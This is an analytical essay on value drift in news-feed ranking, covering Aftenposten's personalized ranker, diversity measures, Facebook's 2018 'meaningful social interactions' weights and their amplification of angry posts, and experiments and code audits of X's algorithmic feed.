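Aftenposten's ranker, which is documented in more detail, gives each article several scores from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. Before the test, popularity counted for 50 percent, recency for 25 and recent click-through rate for 25. In the personalized version, these fell to 40, 20 and 20, and the reader's predicted interest made up the remaining 20. Predicted interest can therefore change an article's total by at most 20 points. The recency score includes the news value that journalists assign to an article when they publish it, so adding the personal score also cut the weight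 of their judgment by a fifth.

Click-through rose from 52.4 to 60.1 percent in the personalized group. Nearly all of the increase came from a drop of 11.7 percent in articles seen per reader, as clicks per reader rose by only 1.2 percent. Holzleitner and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that readers found what they wanted with less scrolling. They also saw fewer headlines that they didn't open.

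The group as a whole saw 245 different articles a day, against 142, and exposure was spread more evenly across sections. This is compatible with the German result, which was about individual readers. If a recommender showed half its readers only politics and the other half only sport, total exposure would be balanced between the two sections even though each reader saw only one.

Some sections lost exposure despite the more even spread. In the ordinary version, Oslo news ranked third by exposure but only ninth by clicks. In the personalized version, it fell to eighth by exposure. Politics fell from ninth place by exposure to outside the top ten, while the magazine and the debate pages moved up. What people saw had moved closer to what they clicked. The figures leave out the articles that editors placed by hand, so subscribers may still have seen plenty of politics at the top of the page.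 Aftenposten put the personalized version into permanent use.

### How clicks can change the news supply

Suppose that two articles are equally appealing, and one in ten people who see either of them opens it. The ranker puts one near the top, where 1,000 subscribers see it, and the other further down, where 300 do. The first gets 100 clicks and the second gets 30. A score based on the number of clicks rates the first more than three times as high, so it stays near the top and collects still more clicks. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views, is 10% for both. Aftenposten's ranker uses both measures but gives the number of clicks twice the weight.

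Aftenposten then retrains its personal model, every three hours, on the past 21 days of subscribers' clicks, using only articles with at least 100 clicks. The first article in the example would just qualify and the second would not. Articles soon go out of date, but what the model has learned about readers' tastes carries over to new ones. If a kind of story got good positions last week, this week's training data contains more evidence that people like it. Verma wrote that the Globe's data scientists remove "promotion bias" to compare articles fairly, but did not explain how.

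Neither experiment tested this loop over a long period. In the German one, the narrowing grew with the number of visits, as it would if the loop were operating. But frequent visitors may differ from others in other ways, and most of the clicks that trained the recommender came from slots where an editor had set the order. Aftenposten's test lasted 34 days, and its results don't show whether the two groups moved further apart with each retraining. During the test, personalization reduced the concentration of clicks on the most popular articles.

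In the last step, editors commission more of what does well. One of Simon's interviewees said the aim of analyzing daily which stories were performing well, and why, was to learn "how we can repeat that success". The Globe and Mail's announcement of one of Sophi's prizes, *The Globe’s proprietary artificial intelligence tool wins major international award*, quotes the head of the paper's content marketing studio as saying that what it learned from Sophi "helps inform our editorial work". Another of Simon's interviewees described limits on this influence. Analysts at that interviewee's organization might tell the editors that the story in second position was doing worse than expected, but the editors were free to say that it didn't matter.

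These statements make the last step plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. Simon warns that people's accounts of their work can differ from what they do, and that they may not notice or disclose how recommendations influence their decisions. The interviews also can't measure the size of an effect. No one counted the stories these newsrooms assigned before and after they adopted a recommender, and a newsroom might have commissioned more crime stories anyway because there was more crime. Simon left out local and regional publishers, which are the main users of Sophi. A publisher could check its own case by comparing dated assignment records with changes to its ranker.

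### A measure that takes position into account

The selection ratio gives a story the same weight whether it appears at the top or the bottom of a page. RADio, a framework by Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2022), corrects for this. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) cites RADio as a promising way to bring ideas about diversity into the design of news recommenders.

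Each recommended story first gets a weight that falls with its position, such as 1 divided by its rank. Adding up the weights in a category and dividing by the total for the list gives that category's weighted share, *q*. If *p* is its share of the available stories and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* × log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* × log₂(*q* / *m*)

where Σ means adding up over all categories, and a share of zero contributes nothing to its own sum. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It always lies between 0, when the shares are identical, and 1, when they have no category in common.

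For example, suppose a pool is half politics, a quarter crime and a quarter sport, and a recommender lists four items from it. The four positions have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent of the total. The order is politics, crime, sport, politics in March, and crime, sport, politics, politics in September.

| Category | Share of pool (%) | Weighted share, March (%) | Weighted share, September (%) |
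|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50 | 60 | 28 |
| Crime | 25 | 24 | 48 |
| Sport | 25 | 16 | 24 |

Both lists contain two politics stories, one crime story and one sports story, so every selection ratio is 1 in both months, but the divergence rises from 0.011 to 0.049. An analysis of a real page would need many lists from each month, because one reordering of four stories could easily happen by chance. A publisher that records how many people see each position could use those figures as weights instead of 1 divided by the rank.

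Applying the same formula to one reader's list and another's would reveal whether readers' pages are growing apart, which Aftenposten's totals could not.

To compare a page with the pool of available stories, a publisher has to record the whole pool, including stories the ranker never showed. Holzleitner and colleagues had no record of everything available at a given moment and used the articles subscribers saw as a stand-in. They calculated a Jensen-Shannon divergence, without position weights, between the two groups of subscribers rather than between a page and its pool. It was roughly 0.06 for the sections subscribers saw and 0.03 for the sections they clicked.

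Comparing a page with its pool can miss drift if editors commission more of what does well. Suppose crime makes up 10 percent of the pool and the ranker gives it 20 percent of the page. Editors see that crime is doing well and assign more of it, until it makes up 20 percent of the pool too. The divergence falls to zero and the selection ratio returns to 1, even though the newsroom now produces twice as much crime news. A publisher therefore also has to track the pool itself, for example by comparing it with a news agency's output over the same months.

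### Whether editorial values cost clicks

The few published tests found no loss of readers from writing editorial values into a ranker, though publishers might hesitate to do so if they expect one. Holzleitner and colleagues summarize a test in which Lu and colleagues (2019) changed a Dutch financial newspaper's recommender to favor what they called dynamism, mostly by giving more weight to recent articles. Over ten days with about 1,100 readers, the recommendations became more recent, more diverse and more surprising. Accuracy did not change significantly, though a test that small could miss a modest loss.

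The other study, by Iizuka and colleagues (2021), was far larger and took place on Japan's most popular news app. The researchers graded articles for quality using experts and a set of rules of thumb. Low-quality articles often got many clicks, but people were less likely to read them to the end. When the app limited one group's recommendations to high-quality articles, click-through, conversions and sales all rose. The app shows advertisements between articles, and every kind of advertiser benefited except dating apps and cars.

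But recency and quality are values that readers largely share. Neither test included a rule likely to reduce clicks, such as keeping a report on the city council above a crime story that more people would open. Aftenposten's test can't show the effect of such a rule either, because both groups had the editors' pinned stories and eligibility rules. To measure how much a rule reduces clicks, a publisher would have to switch it off for a random group of readers.

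Using several rules together is harder still. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes trying to apply published methods to a live newsletter of Associated Press stories. Many methods for increasing diversity or fairness work by reordering the finished list, so they interfere with each other. If a publisher adds a rule for diversity and later one for recency, the second may undo part of the first, even if each worked well when tested alone.

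## Facebook's News Feed, 2018 to 2022: a shift seen from inside the company

Publishers also depend on rankings they do not run. Facebook, which nearly three billion people used by 2021, gives each user a personal News Feed of posts from friends, groups, advertisers and publishers. In January 2018 the company changed what the feed was meant to maximize. Its employees then spent years measuring and arguing about the consequences, and many of their notes are now public.

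Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied the documents before leaving the company in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report on them, that September. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) counts more than 1,300 documents and lists those published by the technology site Gizmodo. Haugen chose what to copy, and the collection mixes research results with proposals and staff discussions. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, warned that the company's internal posting culture makes the leaks easy to misread.

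### A value turned into points

Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

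Facebook also had a business reason for the shift. Memos and training videos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

The proxy objective was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook worked out the weights in little more than a month at the end of 2017. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. Those experiments measured what kept people posting, which may not be what they found meaningful.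 Many people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with no added text earned five times as many points as a like.

Suppose a town's newspaper publishes two posts, one a photograph of a reopened playground and the other about new parking charges. The ranking software predicts how 1,000 users would respond to each.

| Response | Points each | Playground post | Parking post |
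|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 "love" | 10 "angry" |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| "Significant" comments | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| Total points | | 200 | 740 |

In 2017, each reaction already counted as much as five likes. Facebook has not published its earlier weights for comments and reshares, but if each had been worth one like, the playground post would have outscored the parking post by 142 to 120. Under the 2018 weights, the parking post scores much higher than the playground post.

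A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or similar units, so an insult could score as many points as congratulations. Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Even if every response to the parking post came from strangers, and every response to the playground post came from friends and counted in full, the parking post would still lead by 222 points to 200.

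### What publishers, parties and staff reported

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the feed was rewarding divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had spread poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year.

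In November a Facebook researcher looked into the complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't establish how much the new weights contributed, because a report on a scandal might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Estimating their effect would require the same figures for 2017.

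In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported on a trip to the European Union, where political parties had described a change in their own behaviour. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

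These estimates came from people with a grievance, and an outside analysis only partly supports them. For a Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed the official pages of Poland's major parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018 than before. But Civic Platform's posts seem to have turned more negative in 2015, when the party lost elections, and the main page of its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. Much of the parties' online fighting also took place away from these pages. Batorski's figures are therefore better evidence of increased sharing of negative posts than of parties writing them because of the ranking.

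A similar puzzle arose in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study in which shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to shares of posts by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, wrote that they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The shift also came late in 2018, many months after the announcement.

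Facebook's staff could see much more. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, misinformation about politics and health, and anti-vaccine posts. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

If publishers and parties did change what they posted, the feed became angrier for two reasons. The new weights gave a higher rank to provocative posts that people were already writing, and authors who noticed this then wrote more of them. Testing the ranking on a fixed set of posts would have revealed only the first change, so Facebook would also have had to track how many provocative posts people wrote.

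### Corrections, and who made them

| Date | Proposal or change | Proposed by | Outcome | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut all emoji reactions from five likes to four | Not reported | Adopted | Not reported |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions | Not reported | Adopted, extent unclear | Not reported |
| April 2019 | Limit "deep" reshares, which reach people who do not follow the original poster | A data scientist | Later used in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia | Less inflammatory content |
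| July to late 2019 | Give anger and some other reactions less weight | Staff | Rejected | None |
| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting political and health posts for their expected later reshares and comments | Data scientists | Adopted; Zuckerberg resisted extending it | Less false content in early tests |
| 2020 | Cut all reactions to 1.5 likes | Not reported | Adopted | Not reported |
| September 2020 | Cut anger to zero, raise "love" and "sad" to two likes | Staff, in July | Adopted | Less misinformation and graphic violence; user activity unchanged |

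The press accounts name only Zuckerberg as having made any of these decisions. A staff member later wrote of the rejected 2019 proposals only that "the voice of caution won out". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company dropped some changes for political reasons, which Facebook denied.

The boost that Facebook removed for some subjects in spring 2020 was called "downstream MSI". It moved a post up a person's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing the boost for other subjects too. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would thus have judged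 a change meant to correct MSI, its proxy, by whether the change lowered MSI.

Removing the boost only from political and health posts depended on software recognizing those posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated plan written after that change, reports that the software missed many political posts in countries at risk of violence. It outlines a month-long test in those countries of three measures that would apply to every post. One would slow posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares, another would demote posts at least two reshares deep, and the third would remove the downstream boost entirely.

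The case against the angry reaction grew stronger when researchers found that people consistently disliked receiving it on their own posts. Staff preparing the July 2020 proposal were undecided between weights of zero and 0.5, and asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the improvement that followed, and the change in the anger weight may not account for all of it, because Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments around the same time.

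Neither change would have helped the playground post much. With the September 2020 reaction weights and everything else unchanged, the parking post would still lead 690 to 188, because most of its points came from comments.

Facebook acted faster when its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric reduced usage than when part of the metric was linked to misinformation. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that MSI was lowering the number of daily Android app users in India. By the end of September, the company had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and recommended video. It didn't cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero until September 2020, although data scientists had linked the reaction to misinformation in 2019.

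The 2018 change at first fits the definition of value drift, because Facebook decided to favour comments and reshares, but no published document records a decision to favour outrage. The definition fits less well once executives knew about the effect and kept the weights. By April 2020, the remaining boost was a policy that the chief executive had considered and left in place.

### The company's reply

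Facebook disputed the press accounts, mostly over motive. In *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and argued that the drawbacks of some of the researchers' ideas would have outweighed the benefits. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already been counting likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. Other spokespeople said that political division in the United States had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That may be true, but the weights could have favoured angry posts without being the main cause of division.

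In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg told staff that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company focused on profit would do that. The internal evidence on whether people did spend less time is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz read memos that recorded a fall in time spent on the platform. But a November 2019 research note described by Metz lists revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose with MSI in 2018.

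Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to Merrill and Oremus's account of the reactions. Its version starts with engineers who had a new signal and needed to give it a weight. Both accounts give the same dates and weights, which fit an honest mistake in 2017 better than they explain the refusals of 2019.

### The demotion fault of 2021 and 2022

Facebook leaves some posts up but lowers their scores so that fewer people see them, which it calls demotion or downranking. In 2019 a data scientist found that demotion could fail because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

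Another fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, describes how engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was giving wider distribution to posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged for misinformation, when it should have suppressed them. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge faded after a few weeks and returned several times until engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

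According to the internal report, up to half of News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks", which does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the bug but described five "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to The Jakarta Post (2022). Both descriptions could be accurate. If repeat offenders' posts normally made up one view in 1,000, a 30 percent rise would bring them to 1.3. Outsiders cannot tell whether the increase was that small, because neither Meta nor The Verge gave the number of extra views.

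No public account explains what the bug was, but its timing must have made it hard to trace. Engineers looking for a cause in October 2021 would naturally have started with recent changes, and this one was about two years old. The symptoms also kept disappearing while they searched. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists a post by an employee who missed a discontinued tool that explained why a given post ranked where it did. That post predates Haugen's departure, which came before the surge, so the tool was already gone when the surge began, though the company may have had others.

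A variant of the fixed test deck might have shortened the search. Facebook could have kept a set of posts that the system ought to demote and scored them every hour, once with demotion on and once with it off. If the two sets of scores matched, demotion was not working. The test would have had to run continually to catch an intermittent fault, and it could still have missed one that appeared only under the load of live traffic.

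Such a test would not have revealed the problem with MSI, because the software was correctly maximizing the score Facebook had given it. Surveys and complaints exposed the gap between the score and its purpose, and executives had to accept a possible loss of engagement to close it. With the demotion fault, company policy had not changed, and engineers had to find the bug but did not have to persuade anyone that it should be fixed. The demotion fault is the clearer case of value drift, because the feed came to favour posts that Facebook had explicitly decided to suppress.

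### Politics and news in the feed since 2021

News had been losing space in the feed since the MSI announcement. Eight days after it, Mosseri (2018) confirmed in *Helping ensure news on Facebook is from trusted sources* that people would see less news overall, and promised to prioritize publications that users rated as trustworthy.

Facebook next changed how it ranked political posts, and *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) is Meta's dated record of those changes. In February 2021 Facebook began showing less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. In August it began testing a ranking that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts and more to the likelihood that a user would respond negatively to them. Zuckerberg had declined to make a similar change broadly in 2020. Facebook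 warned publishers that their traffic might fall because the August change would affect coverage of public affairs generally.

Users in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023, it said it was relying more on surveys about which posts people found informative or worth their time. At the time, political content made up less than 3 percent of what people saw.

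Meta later reversed direction on political content. In September 2024 Facebook introduced a setting that could increase the amount a user saw if they changed it from the default. Meta announced a new approach in January 2025, and by May it was describing the setting as a way to see less political content, by turning off the default. The May entry was still the latest in August 2026, and Meta had added no figure for political content's share of the feed since April 2023.

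## X's feed: its priorities measured from outside the company

The evidence about Facebook's feed came largely from documents that a departing employee took. Researchers who study X, the social network that Elon Musk bought as Twitter in October 2022, have mostly worked without leaked documents. But in 2023, they could use the choice X gave every user between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, reordered those posts, left some out and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on that choice and published the results in Nature as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

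### Seven weeks on one feed

The polling firm YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they completed a survey and were randomly assigned to one of the two feeds. They earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and taking a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people completed. About 85 percent said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

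Before the study, 76 percent of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so random assignment created two experiments. In the first, 580 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and in the second, 1,841 of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

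The researchers offered participants extra pay to run a Chrome extension at each survey, to see what their feeds contained. The extension saved the first 100 posts the participant would see on each feed, in a file the participant then uploaded. It ran for 784 people at the first survey and 599 at the second, and collected over 260,000 posts. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to label each post's political leaning and the type of account that posted it, and human annotators checked the labels. Each participant's two feeds were saved at the same time, so differences between them cannot be due to the reader or the date.

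| Type of post | Chronological feed (%) | Algorithmic feed (%) | Estimated difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 | +1.0 |
| From conservative activists | 8.4 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| From liberal activists | 12.9 | 16.1 | +3.1 |
| From news organizations | 26.7 | 11.3 | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 | +9.1 |

The estimates compare each person's two feeds, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages.

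The largest change by far was that the algorithm cut posts from news organizations by more than half, with liberal and conservative outlets losing about equally in proportion. The conservative tilt was much smaller. Liberal and conservative activists each gained about three percentage points, but conservative activists started from a lower share, so their share grew by about a third, compared with a quarter for liberal activists. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones on both feeds, as one might expect when 46 percent of the participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans.

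The tilt may come from a preference for conservative posts or from a preference for popular ones. Posts on the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 on the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says he thinks the algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Comparing conservative and liberal posts with similar numbers of likes would help only a little, because posts collect more likes when the algorithm promotes them.

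### What changed in people's opinions

| Outcome | Switching on (points) | 95% interval | Switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
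| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | −0.1 to 4.8 | −0.7 |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 19.6 percent of those who stayed on it considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent of those who switched.

Most of the intervals for switching the algorithm on only narrowly exclude zero, so the true effects could be anywhere from slight to about twice the estimates. Testing many outcomes also raises the risk that one will look significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change. The opinion shifts seem to have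 occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching it off changed little

Switching off had no effects distinguishable from zero. The group that switched off was about three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain this result. The estimate on the combined index was 0.02, and its published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone an effect of 0.12, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

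Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some began to follow them. At the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts made up a larger share of the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than of those who had left it off, by 9.0 points (interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts, so it had already helped to shape their chronological feed.

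The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the opinion shift because it depends on the small number of people who ran the extension. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the asymmetry comes from comparing two groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. A follow-up could settle this by switching the algorithm on for seven weeks, switching it off, and surveying the same people again some months later.

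If the explanation is right, a faulty ranker's effects persist even after an engineer restores an earlier version, because people still follow the accounts they found through the faulty one, and those follows help determine what the restored version shows them. A follow lasts until the user cancels it, whereas Aftenposten's personal model stops using a click after 21 days. An operator could record which recommendation led to each follow. After a fault, it could temporarily give the affected follows less weight or ask users whether they still want them. Deleting them would go too far, since people chose them and may be happy with them.

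### The null results from Meta

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content in these users' feeds changed a good deal and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

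Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta study only switched the algorithm off. Their own experiment also found no political effect from switching it off. On their account, years before the Meta study began, Facebook's ranking could already have influenced whom people followed.

They also cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows, which fits their explanation. But X's algorithm did not affect polarization in either direction, so the parallel is loose. Another possible explanation is that the platforms differ. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to switch on another platform's ranked feed for people who had long avoided it.

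### From a gap between feeds to a change over time

The 2023 experiment compares two feeds in one summer, so it doesn't measure drift. The extension captured feeds at two dates, but the published content figures combine them, and X could have changed its algorithm between those dates without the researchers knowing.

The best earlier measurement came from inside the company. When Twitter began to rank its feed in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users on the chronological version. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample who had the ranked feed. For any set of posts, they calculated

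amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one of the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

If 3 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second saw a party's posts, the amplification is 50 percent.

Between April and August 2020, Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six of seven countries. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. In Canada, the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. Amplification of individual politicians was unrelated to their party. The party and individual results are compatible because politicians in the same party can reach overlapping audiences.

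This is good evidence that a rightward tilt existed before Musk bought the company, but it does not show whether the tilt later grew, because the two studies' measures cannot be converted into each other. Huszár and colleagues counted people reached by legislators' posts, while Gauthier and colleagues measured proportions of the first 100 posts in a feed.

Comparing the 2020 and 2023 results for news directly could be misleading, because the apparent turn against journalism may reflect differences in what was measured. In 2020, ranking increased the reach of articles from most news sources, by 12 percent for those the media-rating company AllSides placed on the left. That result covers links to articles posted by anyone. In 2023, ranking more than halved the share of posts that came from news organizations' own accounts. Reach and share can also move in opposite directions, since a ranked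 feed could let more people see at least one news article while filling most of the feed with other things.

Outside researchers have also used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compares the ranked and chronological feeds of 18 such accounts around the 2022 midterm elections. Half of the accounts followed accounts that Twitter itself suggested. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports on 120 accounts with different political leanings, which collected over 9 million posts in the six weeks around the 2024 presidential election. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarizes the 2024 study's result as a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new accounts.

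These audits used different accounts, followed different people and counted different things, so their results can't be combined into a time series. A sock puppet would be well suited to producing one because it can keep the same follows for years. If researchers recorded its chronological and ranked feeds every month, the chronological feed would show changes in what the followed accounts were posting. A growing gap between the two feeds would be a sign of drift, though it could also come from changes in strangers' posts, which appear only in the ranked feed.

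### A sudden break in July 2024

Two Australian media researchers, Graham and Andrejevic, followed the same accounts over time to look for a structural break, a date when the usual level of a series of figures jumps and stays changed. According to The Independent, they analysed more than 56,000 posts by Musk and by prominent Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning accounts. They found a break around July 13, 2024, the day Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him. Graham reports that views of Musk's posts then rose by 138 percent, likes by 186 percent and reposts by 238 percent, far more than for the other accounts.

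Their method is consistent enough to establish that something changed, but the timing makes the cause hard to identify. An assassination attempt and an endorsement by Musk, the platform's owner, would have drawn readers to his posts under any ranking, and a ranker that predicts engagement would have promoted those posts further without anyone altering it.

Interest in Musk's posts seems to have risen. If views grew to 2.38 times their earlier level and likes to 2.86 times, likes per view rose by about 20 percent. Reposts per view rose by about 42 percent. A boost that only showed the posts to more strangers would be expected to lower those rates. X might still have boosted Musk's account at the same time, but an outsider cannot separate the two causes using counts of views and likes. They would need to know how often the ranker showed the posts to similar users before and after the break.

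### The move to Grok

The largest known change in X's ranking came later. The code X released in September 2025 already used labels from Grok, the language model behind X's chatbot. According to Social Media Today, Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025. In January 2026 X published a rewritten system. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes its ranking model as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, adapted from Grok-1. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the rewrite also removed features that engineers had designed by hand.

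None of the audits above measured the feed both before and after this change, so they cannot show whether it altered the balance of politics and news. Repeating the 2023 captures could test this, but the same classifier would have to label the old and new posts so that a difference between them could not come from a change of classifier. Gauthier and colleagues left the text of the posts out of their public data to protect participants' privacy, so an outside team would need their help to relabel the old posts.

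### What the published code reveals

X has released ranking code several times since March 2023, and the releases show some of what its engineers chose to reward. A file published with the first release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. But the trained models and the data were missing.

Bekavac and Mayer examined X's September 2025 code release, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the component that produced it. They found 13 points where the running code depended on something X had not released. For example, the 30 weights that combine the model's predictions were all zero in the public code because X sets the real values elsewhere.

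Comparing releases can therefore give a false impression of change. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the system still passes an author's checkmark status to the ranking model, which may favour subscribers as much as before. An auditor could also miss a real change, because the release includes old code that no longer runs. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in it that an auditor could have mistaken for parts of the current system.

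The feed's priorities could also drift through Grok's labels. The published code can filter out posts labelled as spam and pass a "low quality" label to the ranking model, but it does not define either term. If X replaced Grok with a version that labelled different posts as low quality, the feed could change while the published code stayed the same. Rerunning Grok on an old post may also produce a different label, so an auditor would need the labels X stored at the time.

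One label marks a post as leaning left, right or neither. A comment in the code states that the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The system can count how many posts of each kind it shows each user, but this is off by default in the public code. Several years of these counts, compared with the mix of posts available, would be close to a direct record of political drift, as long as Grok's labelling stayed the same.

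On August 13, 2026, X filled one of the gaps by publishing its working weights and much of its filtering code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link then counted as much as 40 likes. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Peter Mick compares the releases since then. By Mick's account, the weight for a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 points in August to −55.72 in December, when a like was worth 0.708 points and copying a link was worth 20.

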